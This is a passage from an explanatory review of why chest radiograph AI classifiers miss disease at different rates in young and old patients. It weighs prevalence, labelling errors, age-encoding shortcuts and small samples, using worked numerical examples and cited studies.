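The same problem arises in lending and criminal justice, where it is called infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, accurate estimates of each person's risk can be expected to produce unequal error rates. On this view, a gap in miss rates is poor evidence that a classifier is defective.

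### The dispute over the inverse error pattern

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had called the inverse pattern, in which the groups with the most underdiagnosis have the least overdiagnosis, "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". They also saw it as a sign of bias amplification, in which a model misses the patients whom doctors miss, plus others whom doctors diagnosed correctly.

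The worked example produces the same pattern without any mistakes by doctors or errors in the labels. Young patients have more underdiagnosis than old patients (54% against 16%) and less overdiagnosis (2% against 16%). The example also reproduces the lower false discovery rate for young patients (6% against 16%), which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves attribute to prevalence. The critics are therefore right that the inverse pattern cannot show whether a model amplifies doctors' bias or applies a single threshold to groups with different prevalence.

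*Nature Medicine* published a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in one reply. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, they agreed with several of the criticisms, particularly on prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of an automatic labeller for No Finding. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must address these before hospitals use the models.

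The concession on prevalence weakens Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' account of the cause, but it does not affect the measurements. They had also anticipated part of the criticism in their 2021 article, where they wrote that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence is not, since a patient is still at a disadvantage if the classifier misses her because the disease is rare in her group. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm to patients could be the same whatever the cause, but reply that without knowing the cause, researchers cannot choose a remedy and may not even be able to establish whether the model is biased.

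Two members of the 2021 team soon published results that partly fit the critics' explanation. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained new models to predict No Finding in MIMIC-CXR. At a shared threshold, the standard model wrongly cleared ill Black patients more often than ill White patients, but it also correctly cleared healthy Black patients more often than healthy White patients. Its AUROC and calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies) did not differ significantly between the two groups. Differences in prevalence under a single threshold would produce this combination.

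The worked example matches the results for age less closely. The calibration curves did not differ significantly between age groups, so a given score meant roughly the same chance of No Finding in each, as the example assumes. But the example also assumes that the model ranks patients equally well in each group, and the AUROC was much lower in older patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, likewise found significant age differences within hospitals in the false-positive rates of 116 of 117 chest radiograph models and in the AUROCs of 64 of them.

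### The image has to reveal the patient's age

These classifiers do not receive the patient's age, so prevalence can create a gap in the way the example describes only if the classifiers infer the age group from the image.

Suppose the classifier in the example could not do this, and that there were equal numbers of young and old patients. It would have to use the overall prevalence of 30% for everyone. Both groups would then have a cut-off of 1.42, a miss rate of 28% and a false-positive rate of 8%. The age gap would disappear even though prevalence still differed between the groups.

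Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this holds more generally. If groups differ only in prevalence, so that patients with the same disease status look alike in every group, any model without access to group membership has equal error rates across groups, but the best possible model with access generally does not. They add that when group membership can be inferred from the other inputs with high accuracy, the best model behaves almost as if it had been given the group directly.

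Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, express the same idea as a formula:

P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the patient's group is certain from the image, the sum reduces to one term and the model can use that group's own relation between image and disease. The model has to average over all groups if the image contains no information about the group, and the effect is partial in intermediate cases. In the worked example, if the signs of ageing in an image give a 90% chance that the patient belongs to the young group, the appropriate prevalence is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. The miss rate for young patients with such images is then 46% instead of 54%.

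Jones and Glocker report that classifiers trained to distinguish patients under 60 from those aged 60 and over from chest radiographs reached an AUROC of 0.92 on CheXpert and 0.93 on MIMIC-CXR. The figures for sex were higher, at 0.98 and 0.99, yet sex gaps in disease detection are much smaller than age gaps. This fits the prevalence explanation, which requires both that the group can be identified from the image and that disease is more common in one group than in another.

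These AUROCs come from models trained specifically to predict age or sex. They show that the image contains this information, but not that a disease classifier uses it. Finding the information in the disease classifier's own representation would not show that either, because the final layer can ignore information that the representation contains, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*.

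### How large a gap prevalence can explain

The worked example also shows roughly how much prevalence must differ to produce a given gap. The distance between the two groups' cut-offs is the difference in their log-odds of prevalence divided by the distance between the two bell curves. The gap therefore widens as prevalence becomes more unequal. It also widens when the finding is harder to see, because weaker evidence from the image gives prevalence more influence over the score.

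At an AUROC of 0.92, a gap of 20 percentage points requires the odds of having the finding to be at least 2.75 times as high in one group as in the other. At an AUROC of 0.70, the lowest that Yang and colleagues accepted in their PadChest comparison, 1.5 times is enough. The odds of having many diseases of old age probably differ by more than this between young adults and people over 80, so prevalence could plausibly account for the gaps in many of the 45 PadChest findings where they exceed 20 points. The calculation is only a guide, because it assumes that scores are correct probabilities, which CheXzero was not trained to produce.

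For pleural effusion, the prevalences Franco and colleagues found in CheXpert's youngest and oldest groups would give miss rates of 29% and 18% at a threshold of 50%, assuming the same curves. That 11-point gap is close to the 11.5 points *CheXclusion* measured for effusion in the combined data. But *CheXclusion* compared five age groups from three hospitals and used a different threshold, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

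The 60-point gap in overdiagnosis that *CheXclusion* measured in CheXpert is harder to explain this way. At an AUROC of 0.92, prevalence alone could produce a gap that large only if the odds of No Finding were about 29 times as high in one age group as in another. At an AUROC of 0.85, the odds would still have to be about 12 times as high, for example if the label applied to 30% of one group and 3.4% of the other. In the figures from Bernhardt and colleagues, the odds for women under 40 are only 1.6 to 2.7 times those for women over 40. The youngest and oldest of *CheXclusion*'s five age groups presumably differ by more than these two broad groups, but a twelvefold difference seems unlikely. Some other cause, such as faulty labels, unequal ranking or the small number of very young patients, probably adds to the gap for this label.

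Glocker and colleagues, whose team included all three writers of the 2022 letter, had resampled the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets to correct for racial imbalance, differences in age and unequal prevalence. This reduced the differences in error rates by race and sex but did not eliminate them. The team did not run the same comparison for age groups.

This result cannot establish how much of the differences prevalence explains, because it comes from resampling a test set. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove that if a disease's prevalence in a group changes but ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, a fixed model's representations of each keep the same distribution. Its error rates at a fixed threshold therefore stay the same. In the worked example, adding young patients with the finding to the test set until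 they made up half the group would leave the miss rate at 54%, because the classifier would still score them as members of a group with 10% prevalence. The differences in the resampled data more likely shrank because the patients' ages or their mix of diseases changed. To test the prevalence explanation directly, researchers have to change the threshold or the prevalence in the training data.

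## The view that faulty labels produce the gap

Many of the labels treated as correct in the prevalence explanation are wrong. A wrong label can affect both training and evaluation, because the classifier learns from it and researchers later use it to count the classifier's errors. Researchers who suspect that faulty labels cause the age gap make two separate claims. The first is that automatic labellers misread radiology reports more often at some ages than at others. The second is that radiologists themselves overlook disease more often at some ages, in which case even a perfect labeller would reproduce their mistakes.

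### Errors in reading the reports

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the MIMIC-CXR report of a patient with lymphoma and a fever. The radiologist looked for pneumonia and reported no sign of it, but the CheXpert labeller marked pneumonia as present. If a classifier correctly finds no pneumonia in this image, researchers using that label will count the result as a missed case.

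In 2020, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that automatic labels were "silver" at best, and that errors in them could compound the models' own errors. In their 2021 study, they added that nobody had explored how well the labellers worked in different groups of patients, and that the labellers could be a large source of bias.

Santomartino and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, tested four such tools: the CheXpert labeller, RadReportAnnotator, cTAKES and OpenAI's general language model GPT-4. Three radiologists provided the correct answers by annotating reports for 14 labels. The reports covered 692 MIMIC-CXR patients, chosen to balance age, sex and race, and 3,665 patients from Indiana University.

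Overall accuracy ranged from 83% to 94% across tools and datasets. Error rates differed significantly by age for every tool except RadReportAnnotator on the MIMIC-CXR reports. The CheXpert labeller, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES had their highest error rates in patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. GPT-4 had its highest error rate, 8.3%, in patients aged 60 to 80. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, a news report on the study, quotes the researchers' suggestion that such labelling biases may explain the biases of image classifiers.

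Zhang and colleagues found a similar age pattern for the No Finding label. A radiologist on their team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked No Finding and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The radiologist did not see the images. Agreement was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, with no significant differences by sex or ethnicity. The researchers caution that older patients often have several illnesses, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to label.

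*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* gives a similar overall figure, based on two radiologists' check of 1,000 reports. The labeller identified 99% of the reports that had no finding, but only 70% of its No Finding labels were correct. In both audits, the labeller often applied No Finding to reports that described a problem.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists checked labels against the images instead of the reports. They reviewed 120 images from each of two datasets, 20 for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the label.

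| Label | MIMIC-CXR (radiologist 1, 2) | CheXpert (radiologist 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All six | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The overall figures overstate how bad the labels are. The researchers treated the datasets' "Lung Lesion" label as lung cancer, although many lesions are not cancer. The two radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disputes come from images that are hard to read. But most of the CheXpert disputes seem to come from labelling errors. At least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 of the 120 images, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist. The audit did not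 break the results down by age.

Labelling errors do affect the classifiers. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compared labellers on the CheXpert data and found that image classifiers trained on labels from better labellers agreed more closely with radiologists' annotations.

All this evidence seems to show the opposite pattern from the age gap, because the labels are worst for the oldest patients, while underdiagnosis is usually worst for the young.

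### How even errors produce an uneven gap

Accounting for prevalence resolves the contradiction. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 old patients are truly ill. A classifier misses 10% of the ill patients in each group and never flags a healthy one. The labeller identifies every ill patient but also marks 2% of the healthy patients in each group as ill.

| | Young | Old |
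|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 50 | 600 |
| Truly ill, and missed by the classifier | 5 | 60 |
| Healthy, but labelled ill | 19 | 8 |
| All patients labelled ill | 69 | 608 |
| Labelled ill, and called healthy by the classifier | 24 | 68 |
| Measured miss rate | 35% | 11% |

The measured age gap is 24 percentage points, although the classifier and the labeller both treat the two groups alike. The 19 healthy young patients whom the labeller marked as ill count as misses, and they outnumber the 5 real ones. In general:

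measured miss rate = true miss rate + (1 − true miss rate) × share of positive labels that are false

In the example, 28% of the positive labels among young patients are false, compared with 1% among old patients. This share grows as the finding becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 young patients were ill, two thirds of their positive labels would be false and the measured miss rate would be 70%.

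The gap also remains if the labeller does worse on old patients, which Santomartino and colleagues found was true of three of their tools. Suppose it wrongly marks 8% of healthy old patients as ill, four times the rate for the young. The measured miss rate in the old rises only to 15%, which still leaves a gap of 20 points. If the labeller instead marks ill patients as healthy at random, the measured miss rate doesn't change, because those patients drop out of the calculation.

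A gap caused by faulty labels would need a different remedy from one caused by a shared threshold. In the prevalence example, the classifier really missed more of the ill young patients, and a lower threshold would have caught some of them. Here most of the young patients it appears to miss are healthy, so lowering the threshold until it flagged them would copy the labeller's mistakes.

Both explanations predict larger gaps where prevalence differs more, but comparing AUROC between age groups might distinguish them. False positive labels attach to images that look healthy, so each of these images has about an even chance of scoring above a randomly chosen healthy image. If the true AUROC were 0.92 at both ages, the faulty labels in this example would lower the measured AUROC to 0.80 for the young and 0.91 for the old, whereas a shared threshold would leave the two equal.

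For the No Finding label, the positives are healthy people, who are rare among the old, so the same arithmetic puts old patients at a disadvantage. This may help explain the 60-point gap in overdiagnosis that *CheXclusion* measured in CheXpert, which is too large for prevalence alone to explain. Zhang and colleagues report that No Finding applies to 20.5% of CheXpert images from patients aged 18 to 40, but only 3.7% of those from patients over 80. If the labeller wrongly assigned No Finding to 2% of ill patients at every age, then in 1,000 images from each group, about 16 of the 205 No Finding labels would be wrong among the young, and about 20 of the 37 among the old. A perfect classifier would flag these mislabelled patients as ill, and would therefore appear to overdiagnose 8% of the young patients labelled No Finding and 53% of the old ones.

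The 2% is an assumption, and it cannot be much higher for patients over 80, since fewer than 4% of their images have the label. But a labelling error that small could produce a 45-point gap without affecting the overall accuracy. False No Finding labels would also lower the measured AUROC most in the oldest patients, which is where Zhang and colleagues found it lowest. They too suggest that label errors may be responsible.

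### Disease that radiologists overlook

The second claim is about the radiologists who wrote the reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued in 2021 that their labels, which came from clinical records, might already contain doctors' underdiagnosis of some groups. Their examples, from other areas of medicine, were women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status. They gave no example for young people, the age group their classifiers mostly underdiagnosed.

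Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the 2021 study could not have reliably detected this kind of bias, because the researchers had randomly split each dataset into training and test images. Any bias in the training labels would therefore be in the test labels too.

Suppose 100 young patients have pneumonia and radiologists overlook the 30 faintest cases, but find every case in old patients. An unfair classifier learns from their labels to ignore faint pneumonia in the young. It flags 70 of the young patients and misses 30, but its measured miss rate is zero because the test labels omit the same 30. A fair classifier flags all 100, and 30 of its correct answers count as false alarms. These labels therefore make the unfair classifier appear to treat both ages equally and the fair one appear biased.

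Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the 2021 conclusion. Researchers can interpret a measured gap as underdiagnosis by the algorithm only if they assume that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would also be largely correct, and the classifier could not have learned its bias from them.

The argument is right about what a test set can show, but the example is an extreme case, in which the classifier can learn exactly which patients radiologists overlook. If radiologists overlook patients at random, the classifier cannot learn which ones they miss, and it flags fewer patients in that group overall. In the prevalence example with two bell curves, suppose half the patients at each age are ill and radiologists overlook a random 30% of the ill young patients. A classifier that can tell which patients are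 young will flag a young patient only if the chance of disease is above 71%, because only then is the chance of a positive label above 50%. It misses 29% of the ill young patients and 16% of the ill old ones, and the test set measures this gap correctly.

The measured false-positive rate also rises, to 22% in the young compared with 16% in the old, because the classifier flags many of the patients the radiologists overlooked. Random oversights would therefore make both kinds of error look more common in the young. Radiologists' oversights could still contribute to the gap, but something else, such as a difference in prevalence, would have to produce the inverse pattern in the 2021 data.

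Jones and Glocker used real images to test how overlooked disease in the training labels affects classifiers. They marked a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy in the training data, then tested the classifiers on the original labels. They repeated this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, training ten classifiers each way. Some of the datasets contained photographs of skin or of the back of the eye.

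Where the image gave little indication of the patient's group, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the classifier applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group. The mislabelled group fared worse as the groups became easier to tell apart, and age groups are among the easier ones to tell apart in chest radiographs. For age, Jones and Glocker mislabelled patients aged 60 and over, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not reproduce the gap that disadvantages the young.

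Biased labels can also do harm when they are used to choose the classifier's threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated label errors in mammograms grouped by scanner manufacturer. When the errors affected the larger group, the classifier's true-positive rate for that group was 90% if the researchers chose the threshold on correctly labelled images, and 52% if they chose it on images with the same label bias.

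The closest test of whether Bernhardt and colleagues' warning applies to age comes from segmentation, in which software outlines structures in an image. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that measuring a model's age gap against semi-automatic labels with an age bias gave an inaccurate result, which the researchers call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on those labels amplified the bias, even when the age groups were balanced.

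Because the labels may be biased, one check is to compare the classifier's scores with something that does not depend on the radiology report. Zhang and colleagues tried this with hospital records for 42,877 MIMIC-CXR images. Patients with the same score had about the same chance of a No Finding label at every age, but their chance of a long hospital stay differed by age. Biased labels could explain this difference, but hospitals may also treat patients of different ages differently, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

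Another way is to look for suspicious labels directly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels with a model's most confident predictions and counts the conflicts in each group. This doesn't require labels known to be correct, and it can indicate which group has more label errors and in which direction. However, if radiologists consistently overlook the same kind of disease, a model trained on their reports may confidently make the same mistake.

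There is little evidence on whether radiologists overlook more disease in young people. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, radiologists had smaller age gaps than CheXzero on the same images, which suggests that any bias they have is too small to explain the model's gap unless training amplified it. But these radiologists were annotating images for research, not writing reports during busy clinical work. The correct answers also came from other radiologists, so the comparison would not show a disease that radiologists in general tend to overlook in young people.

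### Gaps on images that physicians labelled

The strongest evidence against blaming the labelling software comes from PadChest, where Yang and colleagues found wide age gaps on images that physicians had labelled by hand. They also found gaps in VinDr-CXR, where radiologists labelled the images directly. CheXzero itself was trained without an automatic labeller. Software errors may widen the gap in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but large gaps also appear without them.

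The PadChest result is weaker evidence about diseases that radiologists overlooked, because the physicians worked from the written reports. If the original radiologist missed a disease, the label is missing too. VinDr-CXR's labels don't depend on reports, but its age data are unreliable.

Errors that are equally common at all ages can also create an apparent age gap when physicians label the images by hand. Some of the 48 PadChest findings appear in little more than 100 of the 39,053 images. If physicians wrongly marked such a finding in one image per thousand, about 39 of its positive labels would be false, more than a third of the total. For the rarest findings, a very low rate of human error could therefore create much of an apparent age gap, but it would make little difference for common ones.

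## The view that the model's encoding of age produces the gap

CheXzero never received a patient's age or a disease label during training, yet it misses disease at very different rates in young and old adults. One explanation is that the model picks up the patient's approximate age from the image and has learned to rely partly on that as a shortcut, instead of on signs of disease.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that supervised disease models encode age without being trained to, and that models encoding more information about age have wider age gaps. Training methods that discourage reliance on age can close the gap with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the models did not need to rely on it. Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the same possibility for CheXzero. Age can be predicted from CheXzero much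 more accurately than radiologists can judge it, and radiologists have smaller age gaps.

The prevalence explanation also requires the model to infer age from the image. Under that explanation, though, a young patient's lower score can be a correct probability, and the remedy is a different threshold. If the model is instead using age as a shortcut, the score is misleading, and developers should train the model to rely less on age.

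### Reading age from a frozen model

Researchers test for age information with a probe. They freeze the disease model so that its weights can no longer change, run images through it and keep the representation from the layer just before the prediction. They then train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the age group from the representation:

chance that the patient is 18 to 40 = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

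The z values are the numbers in the representation, and σ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, so if the probe then works on new images, the representation already contained information about age.

Yang and colleagues studied CheXzero using 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced by age, sex and race. The probe identified patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUROC of 0.94. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged the same images. They identified sex fairly well but were much worse than the probe at identifying age, and barely better than chance at identifying race. CheXzero could also identify age without a probe, by comparing images with sentences such as "The patient's age is between 18 and 40". This was less accurate than the probe but better than chance for most groups.

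The comparison with radiologists gave the model an advantage. The probe learned from images with known ages, while the radiologists had no practice at estimating age, which they rarely need to do because it is normally in the medical record. They also had to choose one of five age ranges, including 0 to 18, which has no patients in MIMIC-CXR. The probe gave graded scores, which usually produce a higher AUROC than single choices.

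Probes can detect age even in models that haven't learned about disease. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probes read age group from CheXpert images with an AUROC of 0.90 for RAD-DINO, which was trained on radiographs, and 0.85 for DINOv2, which was trained on general images. Some disease models contain much less age information. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), a probe on a network trained to detect effusions in NIH images misjudged age by 11.9 years on average. The average error was 13.6 years when guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age.

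Yang and colleagues also tested whether groups of MIMIC-CXR patients differed in prevalence and in their representations. For prevalence, they used the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference in prevalence. For representations, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the distributions of two sets of vectors differ. Both differences were statistically significant, but even small differences would be in a dataset this large. Because both were present, the prevalence and shortcut explanations both remain possible. The researchers write only that the encoding "might drive" the underdiagnosis.

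### How a shortcut could hide a young patient's effusion

Suppose a network learns from images in which effusions are much more common in old patients. Besides fluid, it detects signs of ageing, such as calcium in the wall of the aorta. Because these signs help predict the label in the training data, the final layer gives them a positive weight. In a simplified version, the final layer might compute:

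log-odds of effusion = signs of fluid − 1.5 + apparent age

Apparent age adds 1 if the patient looks old and subtracts 1 if the patient looks young. The table shows four invented patients, with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Patient | Signs of fluid | Apparent age | Score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, moderate effusion | 2.0 | +1 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Young, moderate effusion | 2.0 | −1 | 0.38 | No (missed) |
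| Young, large effusion | 3.0 | −1 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Old, no effusion | 0.7 | +1 | 0.55 | Yes (false alarm) |

The first two patients have the same amount of visible fluid, but the classifier misses the effusion in the young one. It detects an effusion in a young patient only when the signs are strong enough to outweigh the patient's apparent age. Brown and colleagues warn that shortcuts are likely to cause more errors in atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. A young adult with a disease of old age is atypical in the same way.

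The same calculation could describe a model that uses prevalence correctly. Looking old instead of young raises the log-odds of an effusion by 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. If the actual odds differ that much between old and young patients at a hospital, the adjustment is justified there. If the model overestimates the difference, or is used at a hospital where the difference is smaller, the adjustment is too large.

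Brown and colleagues therefore call a model's use of age a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable, so two people could disagree about whether the same model has learned a shortcut.

### Age encoding and gap size across many models

If age encoding causes the gap, models that encode age more strongly should have wider gaps. To test this, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. They trained one for each combination of four labels (No Finding, enlarged heart, effusion and pneumothorax), four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 training settings and three random starting points. They found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

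For networks trained with the standard method, the researchers used probes to measure how strongly each network encoded age, then compared this with its age gap. The correlation was 0.82 for No Finding and 0.81 for an enlarged heart. Networks trained on 14 labels at once also showed strong positive correlations. Judging from the P values, the 0.82 and 0.81 correlations were each calculated from only about 30 networks, because each covers one label and one training method, and the researchers excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.7.

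These correlations are strong, but the prevalence explanation predicts them too. In the earlier worked example, the gap is zero if the classifier cannot tell young patients from old ones and 38 percentage points if it always can. If it identifies the correct group 90% of the time, the gap is 23 points. A model that identifies age better therefore has a wider gap even when every score is a correct probability. Some training settings might also make a network extract more information of every kind from an image, including age, and affect its gap in other ways.

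### Corrections that worked at the home hospital

Besides standard training, the researchers tried five methods that might reduce the gap:

- **ReSample** rebalances the training images so that smaller groups count for more.
- **GroupDRO** gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst.
- **DANN** adds a second network that tries to identify the patient's group from the representation, and trains the main network to make this difficult.
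- **CDANN** does the same separately for patients with and without the finding.
- **MA** averages the network's weights over the course of training, to make it more reliable in general.

With standard training, the miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the two age groups. ReSample narrowed gaps in some cases. GroupDRO and DANN produced networks that closed the gap for an enlarged heart and had a similar AUROC.

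DANN's success in reducing the gap suggests that age information in the representation contributes to it. But the prevalence and shortcut explanations both predict the same result, since a model that cannot infer age cannot adjust its scores for it. GroupDRO's success is less specific evidence, because the method reweights the groups in training without directly removing age information.

The corrections also had drawbacks. For No Finding, networks with smaller age gaps in error rates tended to have larger age differences in calibration error (correlation −0.85), and fairer networks had lower F1 scores. Differences in prevalence between age groups would produce this kind of trade-off. In the worked example, the classifier could give young and old patients the same miss rate at a shared threshold only by overstating young patients' risk or understating old patients' risk.

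To check the role of prevalence, Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test images so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. The age gap for an enlarged heart narrowed, but significant gaps remained for some findings and groups. They concluded that prevalence is not the only cause. They may be right, but rebalancing the test images does not undo what the network learned about prevalence in training, so the result cannot establish their conclusion.

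Developers have continued to build on the shortcut view. Because models may use demographic information as a shortcut, *Stride-Net* (2026) introduces a method that tries to suppress it, much as DANN does. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, report 59% less demographic structure in representations of CheXpert images, with only a slight loss of AUROC. They grouped patients by age, sex and ethnicity together, and the 59% doesn't measure how many cases the model missed at each age.

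### What happened at other hospitals

A shortcut should be least reliable where the relationship between age and disease differs from that in the training data. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the networks they had trained on MIMIC-CXR on CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM, a dataset for detecting pneumothorax. Networks with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a high AUROC on the other datasets too, but the size of a network's gap on MIMIC-CXR predicted its gap on the other datasets much less reliably.

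For age gaps in detecting effusion, the correlation between networks' gaps on data from the source they were trained on and their gaps on data from elsewhere was 0.98. But of the 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, three had a positive correlation below 0.5 and five had a negative one, meaning that networks with smaller gaps on the training source tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The clearest example of a negative correlation the researchers give is pneumothorax with patients grouped by sex and race (−0.50). Corrections for age may therefore transfer well for some findings, and the overall result does not show that every age correction fails.

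Gaps can change because moving to another hospital affects groups differently:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change in one group's error rate − change in the other's

In the researchers' example, a network trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap in underdiagnosis. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of about 3 points. An age gap could open in the same way if a hospital's young patients differed more from the training data than its old patients did.

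Hospitals usually have to choose a model before seeing how it performs on their own patients. The researchers compared several ways of choosing a model from its MIMIC-CXR results alone, across 42 combinations of dataset, label and patient grouping. Choosing the model that encoded the patient's group least led to smaller gaps on the other datasets, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gaps on the other datasets.

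This is some of the best evidence for the shortcut view, because it suggests that relying on a patient's group is risky when conditions change. But the averages combine age with sex and race, so they do not show how large the benefit is for age. They also do not rule out the prevalence explanation, because an adjustment that correctly reflects prevalence in Boston could also be wrong in Hanoi.

### Encoding age without using it

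The main objection to the shortcut view is that a model can encode age without using it, because its final layer can ignore the information. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that a probe replaces this layer with a new one trained to predict age, and the new layer's weights may be completely different from the original's.

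Suppose a representation contains only two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The disease score is z₁ + z₂, and a probe predicts the patient's age group from z₁ − z₂, which is positive for old patients and negative for young ones. An old patient with values 3 and 1 and a young patient with values 1 and 3 both have a disease score of 4. The probe can tell them apart, but the value of z₁ − z₂ has no effect on the disease score.

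Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the information. They compare probing to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. Their experiments covered race and sex, not age. In one, they tested two models on MIMIC-CXR, one trained on MIMIC-CXR and the other on CheXpert. With either model, the underdiagnosis rate under No Finding was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. Because this difference barely changed with the training data, they suggest that the composition of the test set may produce it. Both models could also have learned the same shortcut from the two hospitals' data.

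Yang and colleagues accept that encoding does not prove use, but respond that the gap rises with the amount of encoding and that training against the encoding can remove the gap. This is stronger evidence than a single probe and makes it unlikely that age information is irrelevant to the gap, though it doesn't show directly what the final layer uses.

### What the prediction layer uses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined this more directly in MIMIC-CXR. They took representations from six frozen models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, such as age. They then retrained the prediction layer and measured how much its AUROC fell. They did this for 24 characteristics and 10 findings. The accuracy of the probe that predicts age is given as R²,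 the share of the variation in age that it explains.

| Characteristic | Accuracy of the probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |

The objection matters for sex, because the probe read it very accurately but removing that information made almost no difference to the disease predictions. Removing age had the third-largest effect of the 24 characteristics, so the objection is weaker for age than for sex or race.

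The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding accounted for about half of the variation in these effects. The models therefore tended to use characteristics that help predict disease, which is consistent with both the prevalence and shortcut explanations. Removing age also removes visible changes that become more common with age, such as an enlarged heart, so some of the lost accuracy may come from losing signs of disease. Kim and colleagues do not claim that the models rely on age itself.

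When they removed age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) together, the overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the differences in AUROC between age groups did not narrow detectably. This is only weak evidence against a shortcut causing unequal miss rates, because a shortcut that lowers every young patient's score by the same amount leaves their AUROC unchanged but pushes more of them below the threshold. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* measured underdiagnosis at a threshold and found that erasing age, sex and race information together did narrow the gap for CheXpert patients under 40.

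## The view that small samples and patient mix account for much of the gap

Some of the widest age gaps rest on very few images, and chance alone can push a rate based on so few images far up or down. Prevalence, faulty labels and age encoding, by contrast, could each produce a gap in a dataset of any size. Young and old patients also differ in their position during the X-ray, the tubes and devices attached to them and their stage of illness, all of which can make a finding easier or harder to detect. More data would shrink the errors due to chance but would not remove these effects of patient mix, which researchers can detect only by comparing patients of different ages who are alike in other ways.

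### The images behind the 100-point gap

A 100-point gap for tracheostomy tubes means that CheXzero missed the tube in every image from one age group and in none from the other. Yang and colleagues had 163 images with such a tube across all ages. Their article does not break these down by age, but patients aged 18 to 40 supply about 9% of PadChest and patients over 80 about 23%. If the images with tubes had the same age distribution, about 14 came from the younger group and 38 from the older one.

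If a model's true miss rate is m, its chance of missing all of n independent images is m multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% interval ends at the value of m for which this chance is 2.5%:

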